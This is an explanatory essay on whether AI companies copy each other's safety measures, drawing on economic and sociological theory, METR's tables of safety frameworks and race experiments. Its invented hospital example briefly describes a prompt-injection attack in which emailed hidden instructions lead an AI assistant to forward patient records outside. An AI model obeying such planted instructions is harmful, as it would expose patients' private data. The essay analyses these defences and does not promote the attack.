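# Competitive Feature Matching in AI Safety: How Companies Copy Safeguards and Whether the Copies Protect

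## What feature matching is, and how to tell it from a response to a threat

Feature matching means adopting a safety measure because competitors have it or buyers look for it, whatever its effect on a particular threat. To prevent harm, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems screen what users ask, guard the files that make up a model, pay outsiders to look for flaws, and publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. They adopt some of these measures after analyzing who might do harm and how, and others because a rival already has them, customers ask about them on forms, or they help sell the product.

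Feature matching is defined by a company's reasons for adopting safety measures, but outsiders rarely see those reasons. They see only a list of measures. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from trying to infer the reasons from the list, and to judge from either one how well people are protected.

### Safeguards and the documents that list them

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit harm. Security writers usually say "control", and NIST, the US standards agency, treats the two words as synonyms. NIST's definition covers staff vetting and building security as well as software.

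An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that developers increasingly combine filters with models trained to refuse harmful requests, and that attackers still get through at a high rate. Access limits restrict which people and machines can reach a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter. In outside testing, independent specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, ideally before its release. A bug bounty is a payment to anyone who finds a flaw and reports it. Under incident reporting, a company records harmful events and tells an authority or other developers about them.

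Three kinds of document turn such measures into lists.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards they would require. For example, version 2.2 of the framework from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires stronger safeguards if tests show that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies often rewrite these policies. By October 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4, and Meta had renamed its framework and reached version 2.1, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

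Certification is an outside body's statement that an organisation meets a written standard. The best-known security standard is ISO/IEC 27001. ISO, the international standards organisation, describes it as a standard for an information security management system, meaning the people, policies and technology an organisation uses to manage its risks. ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. As ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains, a company has to get one from an external certification body. ISO also gives two reasons to get certified that have little to do with attackers. Certification adds credibility with customers, and in some industries it is a legal or contractual requirement.

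Two suppliers who have never looked at each other's products may still end up with much the same safeguards because both prepared for the same procurement questionnaire, a standard list of security and safety questions that a buyer sends to a supplier before purchase. One example for AI systems is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which suppliers use to assess themselves. Its questions correspond to entries in a master list of controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025), that list draws on ISO/IEC 27001 and a newer ISO standard for AI management, as well as a NIST framework and others.

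### Matching and threat analysis

Threat analysis starts from the other end. It means working out who or what could cause harm, by which route and with what resources, and then choosing safeguards to block those routes. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, sets out the order of work: identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then set each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities that a path needs. (A company can copy this too. Nothing stops a developer from lifting a rival's list of threats along with its list of safeguards.)

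An invented example shows how much the two approaches can differ. A hospital wants an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can look up patient records. It sends two suppliers a questionnaire with ten boxes: a security certificate, a published safety framework, an input filter, an output filter, access limits on the weights, outside testing, a bug bounty, incident reporting, watermarks on generated text, and a rule that the assistant can't send anything outside the hospital until a staff member approves it. Supplier A ticks every box except the approval rule. Supplier B ticks six: the certificate, both filters, the access limits, incident reporting and the approval rule.

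Now suppose the most likely attacker is a fraudster who emails the hospital hidden instructions telling the assistant to forward patient records to an outside address. Say that 80 of every 100 attacks take this form and 20 take other routes. Both suppliers' filters screen for dangerous requests, and an instruction to forward a file doesn't look dangerous, so they catch only 20 of the 80. Supplier A has no other safeguard on that route, and the remaining 60 succeed. Supplier B's approval rule stops 54 of those 60, which leaves 6. On the other routes, A's longer list stops 18 of the 20 attacks, while B stops 10. In total, 62 attacks succeed against A and 16 against B.

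These numbers are made up, and the result depends on them. If only 20 attacks in 100 came by email and 80 by other routes, about 23 would succeed against A and 42 against B, so the longer list would protect better. Or keep the original mix of attacks and suppose that busy staff approve nine in ten of the fraudulent messages. Then 64 attacks succeed against B, slightly more than against A, even though B's questionnaire is unchanged. This is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues note that people who oversee AI systems often trust them more than they should. Counting boxes leaves out the mix of threats and the quality of each safeguard, and either can reverse the ranking.

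*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly warns that unless audits test real-world security outcomes, compliance risks becoming a "box-checking exercise" in which organisations work on their metrics more than on their defences. A related problem is decoupling, a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does day to day. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, caution that a company's internal practice may be weaker or stronger than its published commitments.

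Copying safeguards can still be sensible. A filter that blocks an attack at one company will often block it at another, whatever the reason for installing it. A small developer with no specialists in biological weapons may do much better by borrowing a competent rival's safeguards than by trusting its own analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation of their scores, that even the leading developers could learn from practices at other companies. They also point out that AI developers can borrow security practices from ordinary cybersecurity. Threat analysis can also be wrong. Showing that a company copied a safeguard takes different evidence from showing that the copy protects.

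### Why similar safeguards do not prove imitation

The similarity of AI companies' safeguards, at least on paper, could be measured with a method from a study of soft drinks. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999) compared the product lines of the ten largest soft drink companies in Japan and the ten largest in the United States. The score for each pair of companies in the same country was, in effect, the number of products both sold, divided by the square root of the two companies' product totals multiplied together. Identical product lines score 1 and lines with nothing in common score 0. The average was 0.87 in Japan, where companies were known for copying one another, and 0.41 in the United States.

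METR's December 2025 table shows which of the twelve safety frameworks contain each of nine elements, such as capability thresholds, weight security and conditions for halting development. The same calculation on that table gives an average of about 0.83. By this measure, AI safety frameworks resemble one another almost as closely as Japanese soft-drink ranges did.

Part of that similarity is an artefact of how METR chose its nine elements. It drew them from features that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, and then looked for them in the other nine companies' documents, so the table leaves out anything peculiar to one framework. But even a perfect measure of similarity would not show what caused it. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) repeats the sociologist Max Weber's classic example of people in a street who all put up umbrellas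 when a shower starts. They are reacting to the rain rather than imitating each other.

Imitation can be hard to spot, as Van den Bulte and Lilien showed when they reanalyzed a study of doctors from the 1950s. Researchers had followed 125 doctors in four Illinois cities as they began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic, and the study became a famous demonstration that doctors take up new drugs because their colleagues do. The original analysis had left out the manufacturers' advertising, although one maker alone had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the country in the drug's first year. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added marketing to the model, the effect of colleagues disappeared. The doctors' own accounts were consistent with this result. 57% said a company salesman had first interested them in the drug, while 7% credited a colleague. Salesmen also led as the greatest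 influence, but by less, with 38% against 20% for colleagues.

For AI safeguards there are at least four kinds of rain.

Companies may add similar safeguards because they face the same threat. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If rival models reach the same level of skill within months of each other, their developers will add similar protections within months of each other too, and each could do so without knowing what the others had done.

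Two companies may face the same law. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. Once such rules exist, thresholds in two companies' frameworks are weak evidence that one copied the other. These rules can't explain the earliest frameworks, which date from 2023.

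Companies may have similar safeguards because the same advisers worked with them. METR, for example, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. By its own account, it has since piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. An idea from one such group can reach five competitors and a regulator without any of the competitors reading another's documents.

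Safeguards also spread when staff change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and engineers and policy specialists continue to move between companies. Someone who built a monitoring system at one company will probably build a similar one at the next. From outside, this looks just like copying, but the person may also bring the reasoning behind the system, which a company working from a rival's web page does not get.

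These explanations can also overlap with imitation. A company may learn of a real threat by watching a rival respond to it, and economists and sociologists have theories of why learning this way can be sensible. A realistic aim is to ask how much of a given similarity is due to matching.

### Four tests

#### Who adopted first, and how soon others followed

Dates can rule out imitation, because a company can't copy what doesn't exist yet, but they are weaker evidence that imitation happened. Asaba and Lieberman describe how one Japanese company brought out a honey drink in 1985, the much better-known Suntory followed in 1986, and 28 companies launched honey drinks in 1989. This was probably a craze, but Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rush and a levelling off, can appear without any imitation. If a product's price falls steadily and the amounts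 buyers will pay follow a bell curve, their purchases will trace an S. The same would hold for a safeguard whose cost falls each year.

One clue is which competitors a company followed. Asaba and Lieberman found that companies tended to enter brand-new drink categories after larger competitors had done so, but in established categories they tended to mimic competitors with similar resources. In AI, the leading developer usually has the most capable model, so it meets a new danger first, and the others meet it when their models catch up. Both feature matching and a response to the threat could therefore produce a delay of some months between the leader's safeguard and everyone else's. Companies that adopt a safeguard well before or well after their own models could do the harm provide better evidence, though adopting one early could still be prudence.

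#### Whether visible measures spread faster than invisible ones

Competitors can copy and buyers can reward only the safeguards they can see, but visibility doesn't matter to an attacker. If matching drives adoption, watermarks and published policies should spread quickly, while weight security and programmes to detect disloyal insiders lag behind. There is some evidence of this pattern. The November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of voluntary commitments, which found that companies were most faithful to measures such as watermarking and least faithful to securing model weights.

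That result has two other possible explanations. Weight security is expensive, and some parts of it, such as securing the hardware supply, would take years. It is also usually kept secret, so researchers who rely on public evidence will find less of it than exists. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) has separate indicators for a bug bounty, which a company has to advertise for it to work, and for an insider-threat programme, which a company has good reason to keep quiet about. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's table include weight security, but a written promise is itself a visible feature and doesn't show what a company does in practice.

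#### Whether the measure fits the adopter's own risks

This test has a good precedent in a study of hospitals. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (*Customization Or Conformity?*, 1997) examined how more than 2,700 US hospitals adopted total quality management, a fashionable method for improving how an organisation runs. Early adopters tailored it to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy, the standing that comes from doing what a proper hospital is expected to do.

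An AI developer's framework can show the same kind of tailoring. Cohere sells to businesses, and its framework concentrates on risks to business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, while most others put weapons and cyberattacks first. That suggests someone considered Cohere's own position. However, similar frameworks are weak evidence of matching when the developers face the same risk. If several models could give a novice the same help with a pathogen, the same threshold may suit them all. A developer can also call its framework tailored when it has just left out the expensive parts.

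#### Whether a company drops the measure when its rivals do

A company that adopted a safeguard only because competitors had it loses that reason when they drop it, while a company that adopted it to guard against an attacker still faces the attacker. Lowering safeguards because a competitor's are weaker is downward matching. Some companies defend it by arguing from marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the models competitors have already released.

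One company dropping a safeguard is weak evidence of downward matching, in which a company weakens a safeguard because a rival did. In March 2025, METR listed xAI among nine companies whose frameworks set out when and how often to test models. By December, xAI was no longer on the list and Meta had joined it, so the total was still nine. xAI had replaced a draft with a finished document in the meantime, and no rival had left the list before it. Evidence of downward matching would have to show that a rival weakened its safeguard first, that another company followed, and that no change in the threat justified both decisions. Similarly, a company that keeps a safeguard may do so because a law forbids removing it or a customer's contract requires it, rather than out of conviction.

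## Why companies copy safeguards: theory and laboratory games

A company can have good reason to copy a safeguard without knowing whether it works. Its customers may be unable to tell a careful supplier from a careless one, so they go by what they can see, or the company may suspect that a rival knows something it doesn't. Economists and sociologists have theories for these situations and several others, though most of these theories are about used cars, job applicants or schools rather than AI. They differ on when copying protects anyone and how easily companies would give up a safeguard they had copied.

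### Buyers who can't judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how buyers' ignorance of quality can destroy a market in which everybody could gain. In his example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car should be sold, but only the owners know how good their cars are.

If the going price is 1, owners of cars better than 1 keep them, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5. A buyer values such a car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them too, the average quality drops to 0.375, and a buyer now values the average car at about 0.56. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

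An AI company that spends heavily on guarding its model's weights is like someone selling a good car. If customers can't check the security, the company can't charge extra for it, and a rival that spends nothing on security can sell at the same price. The argument applies only when sellers know the quality of what they sell, buyers can't find it out before they pay, and good products cost more to supply.

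Although this problem alone would lead companies to neglect safeguards, its remedies give them a reason to copy. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, which put the risk on the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by shopping elsewhere; and licences and diplomas. Each gives buyers something to look for, and once they look for it, every supplier wants to have it.

Real markets rarely collapse like the one in the used-car example, and AI companies sell a great deal. Large customers can try a product, negotiate for damages and leave if it disappoints them. These checks work better for some failures than for others. A customer soon notices that an assistant gives wrong answers, but may never learn that someone stole the model's weights, and the people harmed by the theft may not be customers.

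### A certificate that everyone can buy

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) examined when a visible sign of quality can inform buyers, using the job market as his example. Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so they go by education instead. Spence argued that education can separate good applicants from poor ones only if the good ones need less effort or money to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone faces the same choice, and employers can't tell applicants apart by their education.

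The same reasoning applies to a security certificate. Suppose customers will pay 40 more for a supplier they know is secure than for one they know is insecure. The certificate costs secure firms 20, because they already do most of what the auditor asks for, and it costs insecure firms 60. A secure firm therefore gains 20 by getting certified, while an insecure firm would lose 20. Only secure firms buy the certificate, so customers are right to trust it.

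Now a consultancy starts selling ready-made paperwork, which cuts the insecure firms' cost to 30. With a premium of 40 they gain 10, so they buy the certificate too. If all firms are certified and 80 in 100 are secure, the premium falls to 80% of 40, or 32, once customers learn that certified firms are a mixture. That still covers the insecure firms' cost, so all firms keep buying the certificate. If only half the firms were secure, universal certification would push the premium down to 20, and insecure firms would lose money. Some of them would then stop buying the certificate, until three-quarters of the certified firms were secure and the premium was back at 30.

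| Certificate's cost to insecure firms | Share of all firms that are secure | Premium | Net gain to a secure firm | Net gain to an insecure firm | Share of certified firms that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | any | 40 | 20 | −20, so none buy | 100% |
| 30 | 80% | 32 | 12 | 2 | 80% |
| 30 | 50% | 30 | 10 | 0 | 75% |

When 80% of firms are secure and the cheap paperwork is on sale, customers learn nothing from a certificate, since they would already expect 80% of firms to be secure. Every 100 firms spend a total of 2,200 on certificates. No firm can stop alone, because a firm without a certificate looks insecure and can't charge the extra 32. Spence found the same problem in hiring, where employers can keep demanding a qualification that conveys no information, and applicants are still right to get it. If customers stopped treating a missing certificate as a bad sign, all the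 firms could drop it together and still charge the extra 32.

Even a certificate that perfectly separates secure firms from insecure ones can leave all of them worse off. If 80 of 100 firms are secure and there is no certificate, each firm gets 32 more than a firm known to be insecure. With a certificate that would cost insecure firms 60, a secure firm keeps 20 of its premium after paying for the certificate, and an insecure firm gets nothing extra. With these numbers, secure firms gain from the certificate only if they are a minority.

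This assumes that getting certified doesn't make a firm more secure. Spence's example likewise assumed that education doesn't make people more productive, but he didn't think his argument depended on it. If firms have to fix real flaws to pass, customers get some added security for the 2,200, even when they can no longer use the certificate to decide whom to trust. Only field studies can settle how much real certification improves security.

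The theory is also difficult to apply to AI, because Spence confined it to markets like the job market, where there are many sellers and each appears too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The leading AI developers are few and sell every day, so a company that misleads its customers could lose future sales. Spence also did not measure how much signalling matters. In a later survey of the field, he still listed the size of the effects, "if any", among the problems for research.

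### Learning from what rivals do

A small developer that sees two larger ones install the same filter may reasonably conclude that they tested it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this kind of reasoning. In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint about its value and sees what everyone earlier chose, but not why. An informational cascade starts when the earlier choices outweigh a person's own hint, so that the person would make the same choice whatever the hint was.

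Suppose companies initially consider a safeguard as likely to be useless as useful, and it is worth adopting only if it is more likely to be useful than not. Each company evaluates it privately and gets the right answer two times in three. If a company's evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own evaluation. In this example, the safeguard is actually useless.

The first company follows its own evaluation. The second does too, because if the two evaluations conflict, the evidence is evenly split. Anyone watching can therefore infer both results from what the companies do.

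- With probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, both are wrong and both adopt. The third company now has two favourable evaluations to go on. Even if its own is unfavourable, it is outvoted and adopts. Its choice reveals nothing about its own evaluation, so the fourth company is in the same position, and everyone adopts.
- With probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, both are right. By the same reasoning everyone rejects the safeguard.
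- With the remaining probability of 4/9 they disagree. The two evaluations cancel out, and the third company is where the first one was.

If *w* is the probability that all the companies end up adopting the useless safeguard, then *w* = 1/9 + (4/9)*w*, which gives *w* = 1/5. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, an undecided company tosses a coin instead, which raises the probability to 2/7 because the coin hides some of what the second company knew.

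A one-in-five chance of error is better than the one-in-three chance a company would face on its own, so each company is right to copy. But the group loses out, because a hundred companies that pooled their evaluations and went with the majority would adopt a useless safeguard less than one time in a thousand. In a cascade, a hundred adopters may be relying on no more evidence than the first two had. If cascades are common in AI, a safeguard that appears in all twelve of the published frameworks METR counted could rest on two evaluations.

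A well-informed leader can make this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if the first to decide is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second ignores its own evidence and copies the first, and so does everyone after. Those who decide later would do better if the first were slightly less well informed, because the second would then use its own evidence and the others could learn from its choice.

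Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on little evidence. The three economists describe a possible example among 84 growers in a New Mexico village, who began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. By contrast, when people conform to avoid punishment by others, conformity gets stronger as more people join. If many companies abandoned a safeguard after one modest study, that would look more like a cascade than like obedience to customers or regulators.

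This result depends on the choice being yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee showing that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally settle on the right one, because small differences in what people do reveal small differences in what they know. An AI company decides both whether to have a safeguard and how much to spend on it, but its rivals usually see only whether it has one. Companies also publish some of their tests and reasoning, whereas the model assumes they share neither. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) accept in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that people who watch one another may either pool their information efficiently or stop learning altogether. Cascades are therefore most plausible for safeguards that companies announce without explaining why they chose them.

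### Looking like a proper organisation

Sociologists attribute copying more to the need for approval than to a lack of information. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike, even when this doesn't make them more efficient. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as governments and large customers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who don't know how to reach a goal tend to copy an organisation that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next.

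All three are easy to find in AI. California has a law on frameworks, some developers read Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds before setting their own, and safety specialists move between companies.

The theory's weakness is that one of its three pressures will fit almost any similarity between companies where there is a law, some uncertainty and a profession. DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that the three are hard to separate in practice. The pressures can also push companies towards safeguards that work. A regulator may require a safeguard, or a professional may recommend it, because it stops attacks.

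The idea of decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, comes from an older paper, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations need outsiders to accept them as competent, and that outsiders judge competence by whether an organisation has the accepted departments, policies and procedures. Those procedures often get in the way of the work, so an organisation that needs both approval and results will adopt them on paper and let its staff work as they see fit. It will also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. None of this requires anyone to lie, since managers and inspectors can assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

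Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where results are hard to measure, as in schools. A factory finds out quickly when its machines break down. AI companies know within hours if their service fails, but they could go for years without finding out that a defence against bioweapons misuse is useless. If the theory is right, decoupling should be more common in safeguards against rare disasters than in those against everyday faults.

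Adopting a safeguard for show can still change what a company does. A head of safety hired to reassure customers has a salary, a staff and a professional reputation to protect, and may start to insist on changes.

### When nobody knows what works

Akerlof and Spence both assumed that sellers know more than buyers, as a car's owner knows the car and a job applicant knows how hard studying is for them. Ian Grigg, who writes about financial cryptography, argued in *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) that sellers of security products know no more than buyers about whether the products work. In software engineering, a silver bullet is a product sold as a cure without good grounds for the claim.

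Grigg began by calculating what a safeguard is worth. If an attack would cost *C* and has probability *p*, the expected loss is *Cp*. A safeguard that cuts the cost by a fraction *S* and the probability by a fraction *s* is worth *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *Ss*). For an attack that would cost a million and has a 10% chance of happening, a safeguard that halves both is worth 75,000. But nobody knows *S* and *s*. You can test a gate by kicking it, while to test a burglar alarm you would need a burglar, and one burglar's failure is weak evidence about the next, who will look for whatever gap the first one missed.

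Grigg proposed that if companies can't choose safeguards by effectiveness, they choose them to avoid blame. After a breach, the victim's competitors reassure their own customers by pointing out what the victim lacked, and he assumed that this bad publicity often costs more than the breach itself. If three companies have each bought a different product and one is breached, the other two can say it should have had theirs. Each can protect itself by buying all three products, provided they cost less than the blame would. Once all three companies have the same set, none can be blamed for lacking a product the others have, and the set becomes known as best practice.

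Once companies settle on a set of best practices, the set is hard to change. A company that drops a product invites blame, even if critics have shown that the product is useless. A company that adds one pressures all the others to spend money, which gives them a reason to ridicule it. The cascade model implies nearly the opposite, since a cascade can collapse when one new study appears. Grigg's best practices can survive any number of studies because companies never adopted them on the evidence.

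There is little evidence for the essay's argument. Grigg called his observations on what sellers know anecdotal and said he knew of no study that had tested the question. In *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), he quoted a Forrester survey, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its safeguards as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The survey suggests that buyers can't judge what they have bought, but it doesn't show that sellers can't either, and Grigg conceded that it didn't decide between his view and Akerlof's.

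An AI developer, at least, knows several things that its customers don't, such as whether it vets its staff, how many people can reach the weights, and how often its own testers got past the filters. For those safeguards, Akerlof's account seems more accurate than Grigg's. A commenter on a 2006 blog post by Grigg, who signs himself there as iang, also objected that herding doesn't have to produce a single herd. Companies that sell to banks and companies that sell to teenagers could settle on different sets of safeguards, and a newcomer could then compare them.

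Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a logical reason why lists of safeguards grow more easily than they shrink. In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), he pointed out that a successful break-in proves a system was insecure, but no observation proves a system is secure, since an untried attack might succeed. One break-in can therefore refute the claim that a safeguard is enough, which gives people a reason to add another. But no observation can justify dropping a safeguard by refuting the claim that it is necessary, because someone would have to prove that a system without it is secure.

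Herley's logic applies to claims that a safeguard is strictly necessary, which a company can avoid making. An experiment can refute the claim that a filter halves the number of successful attacks. Incident data can refute the claim that companies with the filter suffer fewer incidents, if enough incidents have occurred. But a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no such data, so claims of necessity are hard to replace with testable ones. Buyers imply that a safeguard is necessary when their procurement questionnaires ask whether a supplier has it and not how much difference it makes.

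### Racing against a rival

A competitor's behaviour can also push a company to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruiting 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing one other company to develop a technology, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

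The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. This was far more than the other earnings, since a typical nine-round race paid at most 18 points if both players chose Unsafe throughout. But the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

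The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The findings in the title and abstract come from later exploratory analysis, which is more useful for suggesting ideas than for confirming them.

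The clearest pattern in that analysis is that players copied each other. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Players also tended to switch to Safe after a rival's Safe move. Anthropic's "race to the top" argument depends on a similar effect, in which a developer with good safeguards leads its rivals to improve theirs.

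The effect of falling behind is much weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the calculation. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who had fallen behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a rival's last move is partly a response to what the player did earlier, so the study cannot establish that one move caused the next.

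The players were also in a very different position from AI executives. They stood to lose only a few pounds, a setback hurt nobody else, and they didn't answer to customers, regulators or staff. Because they chose between two buttons, the game can show downward matching of risk in general but not the copying of a particular safeguard.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies the same pressure purely mathematically, using an economic model in which three AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

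Each company will slow down by a month only if that removes enough danger. Under a rule that binds all three companies, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by at least 0.25 percentage points. This is the lowest threshold. A racing company will delay only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and the other 7.5 come from the value of getting ahead. Racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

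The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at that speed. The model therefore calculates what the common rule would change if companies raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the racing companies' chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The rule is also extreme, since in the 75% case companies would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to stopping.

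The model doesn't include copying of safeguards, because every company spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety. Gan also tried raising that share to 25% for all three companies. They used part of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it was 4.1%. So even a good safeguard that every company adopts may protect less if companies respond to it by taking more risk. But the model leaves out one of the main reasons real companies match each other's safeguards, which is to win customers by being safer.

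## How safety frameworks spread from company to company, 2023 to 2026

Safety frameworks are the easiest AI safeguard to trace from one company to the next, because companies publish them and usually date them. Within about two years, they went from a proposal by METR to a requirement of California law. Copying a competitor was only one of several reasons companies had to adopt one.

| Date | Event |
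|---|---|
| 2023 | METR introduces the idea of a frontier safety policy |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | Governments hold the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish frameworks |
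| February 2025 | Several more frameworks appear around the time of the Paris AI summit |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs Senate Bill 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes the third version of its policy and a verdict on the earlier ones |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign an accord on AI safety at the White House |
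| 3 December 2026 | The six agree on their first deadlines |

### From one company to twelve

Anthropic built its first policy on promises to adopt stricter safeguards if its models became more dangerous, according to its later review (Anthropic, 2026). The policy described the first levels of safeguards in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined. Anthropic hoped to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

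OpenAI used similar logic three months later, with a different scale. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI graded each kind of risk from low to critical and allowed the release of only those models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's framework came in May 2024, about eight months after Anthropic's.

Governments then set a deadline, and the sixteen companies at Seoul promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. METR had compared three frameworks in August 2024, and by March 2025 it counted twelve. Cohere's dates from February 2025, and xAI issued a draft dated 20 February, just over a week after the Paris summit. IBM and Samsung published similar documents that METR didn't count, so at least fourteen of the twenty companies had produced a framework or a similar document.

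Then the list stopped growing. METR had the same twelve companies on it in December 2025 as in March.

### What the frameworks share and where they differ

The table shows how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of METR's nine elements.

| Element | What the company commits to | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Naming the abilities that would make new safeguards necessary | 9 | 9 |
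| Weight security | Protecting the model's weights from theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Preventing people from misusing the model's dangerous abilities | 11 | 12 |
| Halting release | Holding a dangerous model back until safeguards are ready | 8 | 9 |
| Halting development | Stopping work on a dangerous model until safeguards are ready | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing in a way that doesn't underestimate the model | 7 | 7 |
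| Test schedule | Stating when and how often to test | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 10 | 12 |
| Updates | Revising the policy over time | 12 | 12 |

METR looked for nine elements in each of twelve frameworks. It found 84 of a possible 108 in March and 89 in December, though some of the change may come from METR reading an unchanged document differently. By December, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine, as did the three frameworks from which METR had drawn the elements, while Cohere had four.

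Some of the gaps matter more than the total. Every company promises to update its policy, but only seven commit to full elicitation, which means testing hard enough to bring out everything a model can do. Without it, a company may not know that its model has passed a threshold. Magic, which makes AI for programmers, and xAI both set thresholds but don't commit to full elicitation. Amazon and xAI promise not to release a dangerous model but set no conditions for halting its development, even though thieves can steal an unreleased model.

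The frameworks also cover different risks. Eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons, but only six cover AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind and Nvidia include manipulation, and Cohere and Nvidia include unlawful discrimination. Magic and xAI rely heavily on numerical test scores, unlike most of the other companies.

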